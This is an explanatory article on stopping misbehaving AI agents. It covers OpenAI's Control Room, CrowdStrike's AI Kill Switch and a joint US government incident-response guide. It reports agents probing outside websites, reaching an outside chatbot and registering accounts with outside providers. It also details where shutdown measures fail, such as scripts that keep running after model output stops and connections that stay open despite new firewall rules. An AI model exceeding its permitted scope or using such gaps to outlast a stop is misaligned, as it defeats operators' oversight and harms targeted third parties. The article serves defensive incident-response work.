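Operators can find it hard to stop an agent even after someone has noticed a probe. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected that a research model had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, staff were unsure whether it should have, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

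In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code obtains a unique job number from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
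4. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests for output.

Model output can take up to 35 seconds to stop after the order, because the system temporarily stores earlier authorisations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is decentralised and changes often, which would make a shutdown instruction inside each job unreliable. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses all requests. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI applied this refusal to frontier research first and was extending it to other work. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system.

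Control Room doesn't necessarily end the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may continue without further model output. If the agent has already started a script that tries 5,000 addresses on the statistics office's site, the script may work through the whole list.

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells ordinary businesses a system for stopping AI agents, called the AI Kill Switch. An administrator can use it to stop an agent, prevent it from restarting on chosen machines, and remove its access to the business's network. At launch, CrowdStrike said the product would stop agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". The gateway is a central point that carries AI traffic and inspects prompts and responses. Blocking an agent there can cut it off from its model if its model requests go through the gateway. An agent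 whose model runs on the same laptop may never use the gateway.

CrowdStrike's announcement also doesn't specify whether losing "enterprise network access" closes a laptop's direct connection to a public website. A buyer should test this by running a script on the laptop that repeatedly requests a page on the buyer's own site, and checking whether the requests stop arriving when the laptop loses that access.

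The table compares four ways to stop an agent when the runtime is outside the sandbox and the agent has also given a task to an outside scanning service.

| Action | The model | A script already running | The outside service's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop model output | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Block new connections | Continues | Can still use connections that are already open | Continues |
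| Block new connections and close open ones | Continues | Continues without network access | Continues |
| End every process in the sandbox | May start another script | Stops | Continues |

Blocking new connections may not stop a probe, because many firewalls apply a new rule only when a connection opens, and one open connection can carry hundreds of requests. A sensible order is to close the agent's connections at the proxy, stop the model, and then freeze the sandbox. Freezing the sandbox instead of deleting it preserves the script and the contents of memory for the investigation.

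None of these actions removes what the agent has left elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with outside providers, and AISI worked with GitHub to remove material left by the other agent. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use several services. Saul (2026), in slides from Amazon's incident-response team, recommends listing an AI system's keys, service accounts and delegated permissions before anything goes wrong, so that the operator knows what to revoke.

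### How many requests arrive before the stop

Let *r* be the number of requests per second, *a* the time in seconds before an alert, *b* the time from the alert to a stop order, and *c* the time the order takes to work. The outside site receives

*r*(*a* + *b* + *c*)

requests in total. Suppose the agents in one job send two requests a second, each in response to new model output. In the 35 seconds that Control Room may need, they can send 70 requests, ten times the seven probes in the University of New Mexico case. At that rate, seven probes take three and a half seconds.

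The time before the alert usually matters more. In August, OpenAI was aiming to generate alerts within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE. At two requests a second, a probe could send 3,600 requests in that time. If the stop order follows immediately, Control Room's delay adds 70 more, so eliminating that delay would prevent less than 2% of the total. A delay of two and a half hours between alert and shutdown, as in September, would allow another 18,000.

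These figures assume that the agent needs the model for every request. If the agent runs a script instead, the 35-second limit doesn't apply, and the requests continue until the script finishes or something else stops it. The UN statistics platform, by contrast, received an average of only about ten scans an hour. At that rate, taking 35 seconds or even several minutes to stop the agent makes almost no difference, but weeks without an alert allow thousands of requests.

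Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, similarly says in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that defenders still have to know when to use the AI Kill Switch and identify the right agent.

The decision to stop a job can be automated. According to The Insider, a second model monitors the training of all OpenAI's frontier models and can stop a job through Control Room. This could remove most of the delay between an alert and the order to stop, but it would also end some harmless work. OpenAI hasn't published how often its alerts are false or how often it has used Control Room, as CIOL points out, so outsiders can't judge how much harmless work would be lost. CrowdStrike leaves the decision to an administrator, who can check for a false alarm first but may be asleep when the alert arrives.

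### The US guide to agent incidents

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued a voluntary joint guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the guide as the first government effort of its kind for agents.

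The guide is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. A company that uses a commercial research agent is not the main audience, though most of the advice would suit it.

The guide groups ten practices into five stages. Two practices cover preparation, one for technical controls and the other for staff and procedures. The tenth covers public disclosure. The table combines the accounts in The National Law Review, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* and the Russian technology site iXBT.

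| Stage | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit agents' permissions; route network access through a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway; build ways to stop agents quickly; hold drills; give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | Define each agent's scope; monitor its behaviour; test the monitors; place canaries where agents should not go |
| Respond | Set rules for shutting agents down, including when a monitor fails; isolate affected systems; revoke credentials; preserve evidence; find the underlying cause |
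| Recover | Check that monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown systems work before restarting; document the remaining risks |
| Report | Notify affected parties; meet legal reporting duties; share information with the agencies; disclose publicly where appropriate |

A canary is a decoy, such as a false password, that no legitimate task should touch. It can expose an agent exploring the operator's own systems, but the operator can't place one on the statistics office's site. For outside websites, the allowlist, the gateway and the reporting channel are more useful. Without the reporting channel, the office's complaint might sit unread in a general inbox.

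Checks before a restart also matter, because an agent that resumes with the same faulty proxy rule can send the same probe again. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use internet tools, then decided case by case which runs could safely resume.

The guide defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls or limits on the task. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the agent came up with request 3 itself and the proxy blocked it, the operator could reasonably record a near-miss.

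The definition treats an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection, so the same request for the administrative page would fall outside the definition if a planted instruction had caused it. BeyondTrust's article, as relayed by Lebanon24, objects that investigators often can't tell the two cases apart at first, because they have the agent's permissions and a log of its actions but not its reasons. The office receives the same request and needs the same warning in either case, so an operator should use one notification procedure for both.

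In TechRadar, Mitiga's co-founder criticises the guide for omitting identity from the layers it recommends monitoring, which are the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network. The criticism is fair where an agent uses a company's accounts or access tokens, but it matters less for an anonymous probe, which leaves nothing in the identity service's log. He also objects that the guide doesn't address the organisations that agents attack. He writes that four AI developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases by October, and that about half reached an outside party.

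The guide does ask operators to tell those parties. According to iXBT, the guide's reporting stage includes notifying everyone affected and meeting any duty to inform the government. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA, and publish details as early as feasible where appropriate.

A useful first notice to the statistics office would list the times of the requests, the addresses they came from, the paths and values the agent tried, and any credentials it used. It should go to the site's security contact, which some sites publish in a standard file called security.txt. With this information, the office can start searching its logs while the operator is still working out why the agent sent the requests.
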